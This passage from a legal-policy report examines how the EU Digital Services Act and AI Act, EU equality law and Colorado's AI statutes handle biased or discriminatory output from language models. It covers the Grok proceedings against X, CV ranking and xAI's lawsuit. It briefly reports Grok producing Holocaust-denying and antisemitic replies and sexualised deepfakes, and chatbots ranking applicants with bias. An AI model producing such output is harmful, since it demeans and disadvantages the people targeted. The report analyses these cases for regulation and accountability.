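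X appears not to have assessed Grok. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions it. The reports were also unreliable on subjects they did cover, with one classing the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

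This omission may be easier to prove than a criminal offence, because the Commission only has to show that X should have assessed Grok and did not. It does not need to show who wrote a post or what anyone intended. The Commission also alleges that X failed to send it a special risk report before adding Grok's features. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers, though X could argue that Grok is a separate product.

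The duties fall on X as the platform. In January 2026 the Commission could not act directly against an AI system like Grok, as heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* points out, so it relied on Grok's connection to X. The EU AI Act separately imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as xAI.

The Commission leads the case, with help from the media regulator in Ireland, where X has its EU base. It can order interim measures, accept binding commitments from X or find that X broke the law. Before finding a breach, it must send X its preliminary conclusions and let the company reply. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Meta case, about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, took more than two and a half years to reach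 preliminary findings. The Commission's earlier case against X took almost two years to produce the €120 million fine. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come around the start of 2028.

### How much of the 2026 proceedings concerns text

Sexualised images dominate the Commission's case and also outnumber text in the French one, although much of the French case concerns neither.

| Proceeding | Discriminatory text | Sexualised images | Other matters |
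|---|---|---|---|
| French investigation, February 2026 | 1 of 7 offences (Holocaust denial) | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7, on data and the running of the platform |
| French judicial investigation, May 2026 | 1 of 9 offences (Holocaust denial) | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9, including privacy and data security |
| Commission proceedings on Grok, January 2026 | Not named, but within the general terms | The main example of illegal content | The missing risk report |

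The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions sexually explicit images, child abuse material, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. The fuller announcement that IT-Online reprinted mentions the antisemitic posts only once, in the background section, in connection with the September request for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, spoke only of sexual deepfakes when she announced the case.

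The Commission could still act on Grok's text. It is investigating the risks of Grok's "functionalities" in general and mentions images only as an example of illegal content. If it found that X should have assessed Grok before launch, the finding would also apply to antisemitic replies. The remedies may be narrower. The restrictions that X announced in January 2026 concerned photo editing, and the Commission could settle the case in return for further commitments on images, leaving Grok's text unchanged.

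The Commission also extended its older investigation of X to cover the company's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. The extension concerns which posts X shows people, including hateful posts by human users, not what Grok writes.

### The same reply in a private chat or a standalone chatbot

If Grok had given the Auschwitz answer to one person in a private chat, the French denial offence would probably not apply, because it covers public statements. A prosecutor might argue that a chatbot open to millions of people speaks to the public even if each user sees a different reply. No French court is known to have ruled on this. A user insulted in private would have to rely on equality law, where the argument that a chatbot's insults amount to harassment is still untested.

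The DSA could cover a private chat with Grok inside X, at least indirectly. If Vergnolle is right that every version of Grok is part of X or a related system, X has to include private replies in its risk assessment. The Commission has not yet said which uses of Grok it considers covered. Its proceedings concern Grok's features within X.

A chatbot with no social network attached is harder to bring under the DSA, because the law defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, and a private conversation does not do that. The Commission avoided this problem with ChatGPT by classing it as a search engine. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot with "very large" status under the law. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to comply with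 the risk duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million users in the EU, but ChatGPT can also answer without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess it too. Otherwise, a Holocaust-denying answer based on a web search would fall under the risk duties, while the same answer written without a search might not.

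Most other chatbots have too few users for these duties to apply. Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025. If that figure is worldwide, more than half of those users would have to be in the EU for a standalone Grok to reach the threshold, and the Commission would still have to show that it works as a search engine.

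## The EU AI Act's bias duties for hiring, education and general-purpose models

The EU AI Act of 2024, unlike the Digital Services Act, regulates AI systems and models directly, but it contains no general ban on discriminatory text. Its bias duties depend on a system's purpose or a model's capability. A system for a sensitive task, such as sorting job applications, is classed as "high-risk", and both its developer and the employer that uses it have duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties concerning large-scale harm.

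The high-risk duties for hiring and education do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Hiring and education systems on the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. In employment, it covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, such as those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers systems for making decisions on promotion, dismissal and working conditions, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring performance. In education, it covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating in tests.

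This list clearly covers the CV ranking and the essay mark, but not the insult in a chat. It probably doesn't cover the reference letters either, because a chatbot that helps a professor phrase a letter is not usually intended for evaluating candidates, even though the letter may influence the same decision.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

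- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement. For example, it might tell a teacher that some marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing the documents.

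A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption from high-risk status. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Software that ranks CVs does this almost by definition, so it will nearly always be high-risk.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers CV summaries. A developer could describe a summary as preparatory, since the recruiter still makes the decision, but Zollo and colleagues found that a summary can bias that decision. Selecting which of an applicant's strengths to mention is arguably a way of evaluating the applicant, so the exemption should not cover summaries that do this.

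The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidance on these rules. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May and was open for comment until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Under the draft, a company cannot avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A recruitment tool can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, if the tool materially influences that decision (Angene, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, 2026).

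The developer initially decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its assessment before launch, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry. Outsiders will still see which condition the developer relies on, but the entry no longer has to summarise why the developer thinks it meets that condition.

### What developers must do about bias

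Article 10 contains the Act's main duty on bias. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. For example, an essay-marking system trained only on essays by native speakers would be a poor fit for a school where many pupils learned the language late.

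This duty suits software trained for a single task better than it suits a tool built on a language model. A company that sells a CV ranker often buys access to someone else's model and never sees the training data. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argues that Article 10 affects the model's developer only if the developer is also responsible for the high-risk system. The seller can still examine the data it controls, such as the CVs it uses for testing.

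The Omnibus partly addresses this problem. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and it can now be fined if it does not. Whether the agreement will include details of the training data depends on how the authorities interpret the duty.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. If a system continues to learn after launch, the developer must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that its biased outputs affect what it learns next. For example, a CV ranker that places women too low may lead an employer to hire fewer of them. If the ranker then learns from the employer's hires, that data will reinforce its bias against women.

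Article 9 requires developers to test a system before launch, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Developers must state in the instructions how well the system works for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". Unlike China's standard, the AI Act gives no numbers, and it does not require developers to compare results between men and women or between ethnic groups. European technical standards are meant to supply the detail, but they are late, which was one of the reasons for the Omnibus. Developers of hiring and education systems assess their own compliance, without an outside certifier. Until the standards arrive, a developer can choose a lenient test and still claim to have followed the Act.

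### Duties of employers and schools

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the system. Deployers must monitor how the system works, suspend it if it appears to endanger people's rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people, including job applicants, when such a system helps make decisions about them.

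None of these duties expressly requires an employer to compare the results for different groups. An employer could read every instruction, train its recruiters and still not know that its software rejects minority applicants more often. An employer that did discover unlawful discrimination might have to report it, because the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

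Article 27 requires some deployers to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using a system, the deployer must describe how it plans to use the system, which groups may be affected, what harm they might suffer and what it will do if that harm occurs. The duty applies to public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and certain users of credit and insurance systems. A state school that marks essays with AI would have to do an assessment, but a private company ranking CVs for its own vacancies would not. CDT criticises the duty for leaving out the vast majority of organisations.

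Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could learn, for instance, that a low ranking kept her CV from reaching a recruiter. But she would not learn how the system ranked the other applicants, and she would need that information to show that it disadvantages women.

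### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine for breaching most of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving the authorities false information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small companies the lower of the two amounts applies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to slightly larger firms (small mid-caps). The fines go to public budgets, so someone who suffered discrimination has to seek compensation under other laws.

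National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developer if the same company or group built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. In either case, an unrelated employer that uses the system remains under its national authority.

National equality bodies can also ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation they need for their work, and the authority must request it from the developer or deployer if necessary. This could help victims more than the fines, because an equality body supporting a rejected applicant could obtain the developer's test results, which the applicant could not easily get alone.

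### When an employer becomes a "provider"

If a firm uploads job applications to a general chatbot and asks it to rank them, either the chatbot's developer or the firm could be the "provider" of a high-risk system, with all the duties that Article 10 and the related rules impose. Which of them is the provider depends mainly on the chatbot's "intended purpose", meaning the use its developer describes in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents.

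| How the developer presents the chatbot | Who is the provider? | The firm's role |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises it for screening job applicants | The chatbot's developer | Deployer |
| Markets it for all kinds of work without clearly excluding hiring | Probably the chatbot's developer, under the draft guidelines | Deployer |
| Clearly excludes hiring in all its documents | The firm, if it gives the chatbot this new purpose | Provider and deployer |

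The middle row reflects paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft. DLA Piper (2026) reads it as presuming that broadly marketed AI systems have high-risk purposes unless the developer takes clear and coherent steps to exclude them. A clause in the terms of service may not be enough, especially if the company also promotes its chatbot to human resources departments, as many companies do.

If the developer has properly excluded hiring from the chatbot's intended uses, Article 25 applies. It treats a deployer as the provider if the deployer changes the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", in a way that makes it high-risk. It is uncertain whether simply using the chatbot to rank CVs counts as such a change.

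The firm could argue that only the developer can define the intended purpose, so a customer does not change it by ignoring the terms. It could also cite the Act's separate term for uses outside the intended purpose, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". But Article 25's rule on changes of purpose does not require a technical modification, which a different rule in the article covers. People usually repurpose a chatbot by giving it new instructions, so the rule's mention of general-purpose systems would achieve little if instructions never counted. If the firm's argument succeeded, nobody would have the developer's duties for a system that ranks people for jobs.

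The firm therefore probably becomes a provider once it makes the chatbot part of its hiring process, for example by writing a standard prompt that scores every application. If a recruiter pastes in two CVs on a single occasion, against company policy, that is closer to misuse. The rule does not apply yet, so no court has ruled on this distinction.

As a provider, the firm would need a risk management system, a quality management system and technical documentation that it keeps for ten years. It would have to assess the system's compliance, sign a declaration, add the CE mark (the EU's conformity label for products) and register the system. It would also have to comply with Article 10, although it has never seen the chatbot's training data.

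A chatbot's developer normally has to help a company in this position, and the Omnibus specifies that this help includes documentation, information about known limitations and technical access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, as in the last row of the table. The firm could invoke the separate duty to make a written agreement with suppliers, but an ordinary chatbot subscription is unlikely to include one.

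In practice, a firm in the last row could hardly comply and would have to stop or buy a system built for recruitment. That is reasonable for a large employer with lawyers, but a small business may not realise that typing a prompt has given it a developer's duties. Whichever row applies, the firm is already liable under equality law if the ranking discriminates.

### The delay and the new rule on sensitive data

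The Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force on 27 July (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). Its preamble justifies the 16-month delay by citing late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their authorities. These were real problems, since companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance without knowing how regulators would measure it. But applicants and students now have to wait longer for protections that the EU adopted in 2024.

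Some systems may never come under the high-risk rules. The Act exempts those already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system by then can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so an AI system that marks work in state schools would eventually be covered, but a private employer's CV ranker has no such deadline. The exemption also seems to extend to the right to an explanation, because it covers the whole Act except the outright prohibitions.

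The exemption gives companies a reason to launch hiring tools before the deadline and avoid major changes afterwards. It may not last long for tools built on language models, since sellers often replace the underlying model. But the Act does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change to the design.

The Omnibus also changed the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias. To find out whether a CV ranker disadvantages an ethnic minority, an employer may need to know the applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law places special restrictions on using data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original AI Act made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

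Companies may use the data only if it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, record why they needed it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. When the Commission proposed the change, the EU's data protection bodies recommended strict necessity and a clearly limited scope, according to National Law Review.

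The condition on synthetic data limits how often companies can use the exception. Developers can test a language model with invented CVs, as Zollo and colleagues did, without knowing any real person's ethnicity. They would need real data mainly to find out how a system treats actual applicants, who differ in education and career as well as ethnicity. A small employer has too few applicants to detect a pattern, and the ban on sharing appears to prevent it from pooling applicants' sensitive data with other employers.

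The exception in Article 4a already applies, so companies can use it to prepare for 2027. It expressly does not require deployers, or developers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. An employer can therefore choose not to use it to check whether its software discriminates.

### Discrimination as a "systemic risk"

The rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of how the model is used. Developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can designate others, for example because they have many users.

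Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The examples in Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, include harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to individuals, communities or societies.

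The Commission left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from almost 1,000 participants. According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), earlier drafts required companies to assess the risk of discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, made this optional, along with assessing risks related to privacy, threats to democracy and hateful content. Companies still had to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

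The drafters gave two reasons for the change. They read the definition of systemic risk as covering only risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities, and less advanced models can also discriminate. They also argued that the optional risks were better handled under other rules, including the AI Act's own rules on high-risk systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues suspect a third reason, pressure from companies. At a workshop on the draft, a participant spoke of the need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

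The politicians who had led the negotiations on the AI Act objected in a public letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, arguing that a model's wide use can make a risk systemic even if the risk is unrelated to the model's most advanced capabilities. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the Act in the European Parliament, add that Recital 110 comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for advanced AI. That code includes an explicit call for developers to address bias and discrimination.

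CDT challenged both of the drafters' reasons. It cited research in which larger models became more prejudiced against African American English as they became better at understanding it. If that holds more widely, some discrimination does grow with capability. CDT also argued that the other laws leave gaps. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems rather than models, and many systems built on a powerful model are not high-risk. The Digital Services Act's risk duties do not cover every powerful model.

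The drafters' argument about the definition is reasonable. The words "specific to" are in the binding text, while a recital only helps to interpret it, and even small, old models produce stereotypes. But under their reading, it is hard to explain why legislators named discrimination as an example of a systemic risk. Their claim about other laws is weaker, because a biased answer from a chatbot that is not used for hiring, education or another listed purpose falls outside the high-risk rules, regardless of how many people read it.

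### What the final Code requires

The final version of July 2025 dropped the optional list. Under the text, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, a company must treat the four risks that were compulsory in the third draft as systemic. It must also compile its own list of possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them are systemic. The examples it must draw on include "non-discrimination" and hateful content, and the text lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of risk.

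A company now has to consider discrimination, but the Code also says that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A company can therefore put discrimination on its initial list of risks and then remove it after deciding that weaker models discriminate too. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting process, welcomes the change in its assessment, *GPAI Code of Practice*, but its conclusion that the Code no longer treats fundamental rights as secondary is only partly true.

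If the company treats discrimination as a systemic risk, it must develop scenarios of how the harm might happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. It must reduce an unacceptable risk before releasing the model and report its work to the AI Office. If it decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, it does not have to take any of these steps for discrimination. ALLAI objects that companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

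Regardless of this choice, if a company learns that its model has led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the Code requires it to report the breach within 15 days. Unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify, but the company behind the model will rarely hear about it unless an employer, a victim or a court draws attention to it.

ALLAI reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on systemic risk, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and will apply to older ones from 2 August 2027. The Commission has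 been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine over discriminatory text appears to be publicly known.

### What the equality directives and the GDPR already cover

The drafters were right that other laws cover part of the problem. While the high-risk rules are delayed, rejected applicants and students depend mainly on the EU's equality directives and the GDPR. The directives protect different groups in different areas of life:

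| Directive | Protected characteristics | Main areas |
|---|---|---|
| Race Equality Directive (2000) | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection, goods and services |
| Employment Equality Directive (2000) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
| Directives on equal treatment of women and men (2004 and 2006) | Sex | Work, vocational training, goods and services |

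All of these characteristics are protected in hiring, so the directives cover the CV ranking well. They protect far fewer characteristics in schools. A pupil whose essay gets a lower mark because of ethnicity can rely on EU law, but a pupil who loses marks because of a disability or religion generally has to rely on national law. University students are better protected, because the EU's Court of Justice has counted most university courses as vocational training.

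Once victims establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer or school has to prove that there was none. But those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to information about the person who got the job, although a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information. An applicant rejected by software faces the same problem, and may not even know that the employer used it.

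Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and challenge the result.

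Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but employers may not be able to avoid it by having a recruiter approve each ranking. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a CV ranking could count if recruiters rarely look beyond the top of the list. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that people subject to such decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Applicants can already use this right, without waiting for Article 86 of the AI Act.

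Article 22 of the GDPR regulates how an organisation makes a decision and does not forbid unequal results. A biased ranking of applicants can comply with it if a recruiter genuinely reviews each application, although the ranking may still break equality law.

The equality directives and Article 22 work best when a decision has harmed a particular person. The reference letters fit that description badly, although each at least concerns an identifiable woman. If a chatbot consistently describes engineers as men and cleaners as migrants, the GDPR does not apply to the stereotype, because a statement about a whole group is not personal data. Equality law can sometimes apply without an identified victim, but a chatbot's general remarks will rarely meet the conditions from *Feryn*. The high-risk rules do not apply either, because answering general questions is not listed in Annex III.

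Only the AI Act's rules on systemic risk could require a company to measure this kind of bias across millions of answers. They apply only to the most capable or widely used models, and under the Code the company can decide that the bias is not a systemic risk.

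## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and its repeal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state with a broad law requiring developers and users of AI to limit "algorithmic discrimination", as Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024) had anticipated when the bill passed. Like the EU AI Act, the law, Senate Bill 24-205, imposed extra duties for high-risk systems, but it required more of the companies that use them. An employer would have had to take reasonable care that the software did not discriminate, whereas the EU act requires an employer to follow the developer's instructions and supervise the software.

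Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law was never enforced. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with "reservations", the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and a federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent discrimination. From 1 January 2027 companies will mainly have to tell people when software has influenced an important decision about them.

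### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. This covered both direct and indirect discrimination. The protected characteristics included limited proficiency in English, which the EU's equality directives do not name. Because the treatment or impact had to be unlawful under existing law, a gap between groups that an employer could justify would probably not have counted.

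A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" about someone, or was a substantial factor in one. These decisions concerned education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The act defined "substantial factor" to include any AI-generated content about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. That would have covered a CV summary as well as a ranking, and perhaps a reference letter.

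Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination arising from the intended and contracted uses of their systems. They had to give deployers documentation on training data, known limitations and their steps against bias. They also had to publish a summary. Deployers owed the same duty of care and needed a risk management programme.

The most demanding duty for deployers was the impact assessment, due every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. An employer would have had to record the system's purpose, data and performance, whether it posed a foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and, if so, what had been done to reduce that risk. The act prescribed no test or pass mark, so a careless employer could have written a reassuring assessment, but it would still have had to consider the risk every year. Deployers with fewer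 than 50 employees could have skipped the programme and the assessment under certain conditions.

A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, according to a briefing from the New Mexico Legislature. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A company that met all the specific duties would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

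The act's list of technologies that were not high-risk included software that answers questions in natural language, provided that its usage policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. This condition made almost no difference, although it resembles a rule on content. The exclusion lapsed as soon as a chatbot became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and a chatbot that never played that role was not high-risk anyway. Regardless of the usage policy, the act covered a chatbot that ranked CVs but not a racist insult in a chat.

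### xAI's argument that the act compelled speech

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. Its main argument relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech and stops the government from forcing people to express its views.

In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI treated Grok's answers as the company's own speech. It argued that Grok was a high-risk system because people use it for consequential decisions, such as when human resources staff screen and summarise CVs with it. xAI would therefore have had to guard against algorithmic discrimination, which it said meant changing Grok. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), the company expected to alter the model's training and fine-tuning, its standing instructions and its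 outputs.

xAI added that these changes would not be neutral. The act's definition exempted some uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to xAI, Colorado had thereby chosen which unequal treatment was acceptable, and a developer that followed the definition would be promoting the state's opinions on racial justice. The company also objected to having to describe its product's risks of discrimination to customers, the public and the attorney general.

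The best reply is that the act governed decisions, not speech. Grok could still output any opinion about race, sex or history. The duties began only when someone used the output to make a decision about a person's job, loan or home, and the developer's duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses. US courts have long accepted that discrimination law can affect words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign but is still a rule about conduct. A low score that keeps an applicant from an interview is likewise closer to conduct than to the expression of an opinion.

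This reply works better for a company that sells a CV ranker than for the developer of a general-purpose model, who does not decide whom to hire and sells the same model for conversation. Retraining Grok to score CVs more evenly might also change its answers to unrelated questions. xAI could have limited this problem by giving employers a separately adjusted version or by excluding hiring from Grok's intended uses. The law also presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it kept its documentation in order, so the pressure to retrain the model was weaker than the complaint suggests.

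The objection to compulsory disclosure needs a different answer, because disclosure plainly is speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, offered one in a separate case, xAI's challenge to a California law on training data. It argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. A judge refused to block the California law in March 2026, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025), finding that xAI had not shown that the law would expose trade secrets. On this argument, it is easier to defend requiring a company to disclose facts about training data than requiring it to state that its own product may discriminate, which involves more judgement.

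xAI also argued that the act was too vague, and that it interfered with commerce between states because it protected Colorado residents wherever a company used the AI. The company made much of the doubts of Colorado's own leaders. Weiser, who had to defend the act, had called it "really problematic" in August 2025. That helps to explain the repeal, but a law can be bad policy and still be constitutional.

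### The Justice Department's equal protection argument

On 24 April the federal Justice Department joined the lawsuit on xAI's side. This was its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, under which a state needs an exceptionally strong reason to treat people differently by race. xAI had also made an equal protection claim. The department's argument does not depend on Grok's output being speech, so pointing out that the act governed decisions does not rebut it.

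The Justice Department (2026) objected that the act required companies to prevent even unintentional disparate impact. According to its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a deployer that monitors its system's results will inevitably find disparities. Fearing liability, it will adjust the system until they disappear, even if no court has found them unlawful. The department argues that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", so a law against discrimination leads companies to make decisions based on race and sex.

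However, the act covered only unlawful disparities, so it did not require equal results, and an employer could have kept a practice that it could justify. An employer can also reduce a disparity without favouring anyone, by dropping a requirement that the job does not need or by hiding applicants' names from the model, which narrowed the gap in Zollo and colleagues' experiment with CV summaries. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex, so a Colorado employer could not lawfully have complied by giving minority applicants extra points.

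The department's argument about incentives is stronger. A cautious employer might quietly even out its results rather than justify a disparity to the attorney general. But the same incentive exists under federal employment law, which also prohibits disparate impact and is the subject of a separate federal legal opinion. If that incentive made the Colorado act unconstitutional, much of US discrimination law would be in doubt.

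The department also attacked the exemption for diversity as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms, but the exemption was narrower than that. It covered only AI used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, such as software that advertises a vacancy more widely. It did not cover choosing between people who had already applied, and it gave no protection from other discrimination laws. Its wording could still have included a system that showed a job advertisement to one racial group and hid it from another. A court might well have found that unconstitutional, but the state could have lost the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

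### The lawsuit after the repeal

No court has ruled on any of these arguments. On 27 April, with the parties' agreement, a magistrate judge paused the case and barred Weiser from enforcing the act or starting an investigation. The order also applies to any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. Read literally, the new act repeals the old one only from 1 January 2027, so the order also matters for the second half of 2026, when the old duties were due to apply.

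xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the new act to request a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking a law while a case continues. The attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If Colorado adopted its rules on 31 December, for example, xAI could wait until 28 January, and the ruling might take months more. The order isn't limited to xAI, so violations by any company in that period would go unpunished unless the court changed it.

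The case was still open in mid-November 2026, but the repeal removed most of what was in dispute. The new act contains no definition of algorithmic discrimination, no duty of reasonable care and no exemption for diversity. xAI would have to amend its complaint, but could still argue that the remaining disclosures are compelled speech. The Justice Department would struggle to find anything in the new act that pushes companies to balance their results. Federal opposition continues, however, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has objected to the new act too.

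### Which systems the 2026 act covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data and produces output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

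The act covers decisions in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It leaves out legal services, which the 2024 act included. Health care organisations and insurers have broad exemptions for their main business, though not for hiring. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the act has no exemption for small organisations and applies to nonprofits.

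The new law also excludes chatbots, but on different conditions. The old act required a chatbot's usage policy to prohibit discriminatory content, which was the act's only reference to what a chatbot writes. Now the policy must instead prohibit people from using the chatbot's output in consequential decisions, and nobody may market, configure or intend the chatbot for that purpose. A general chatbot therefore probably loses the exclusion when an employer uses it to rank CVs, even if the developer's policy prohibits this, because the employer intends it for a consequential decision. xAI would find it hard to claim the exclusion for Grok if it marketed Grok as it does in its complaint, which presents Grok as useful for screening CVs.

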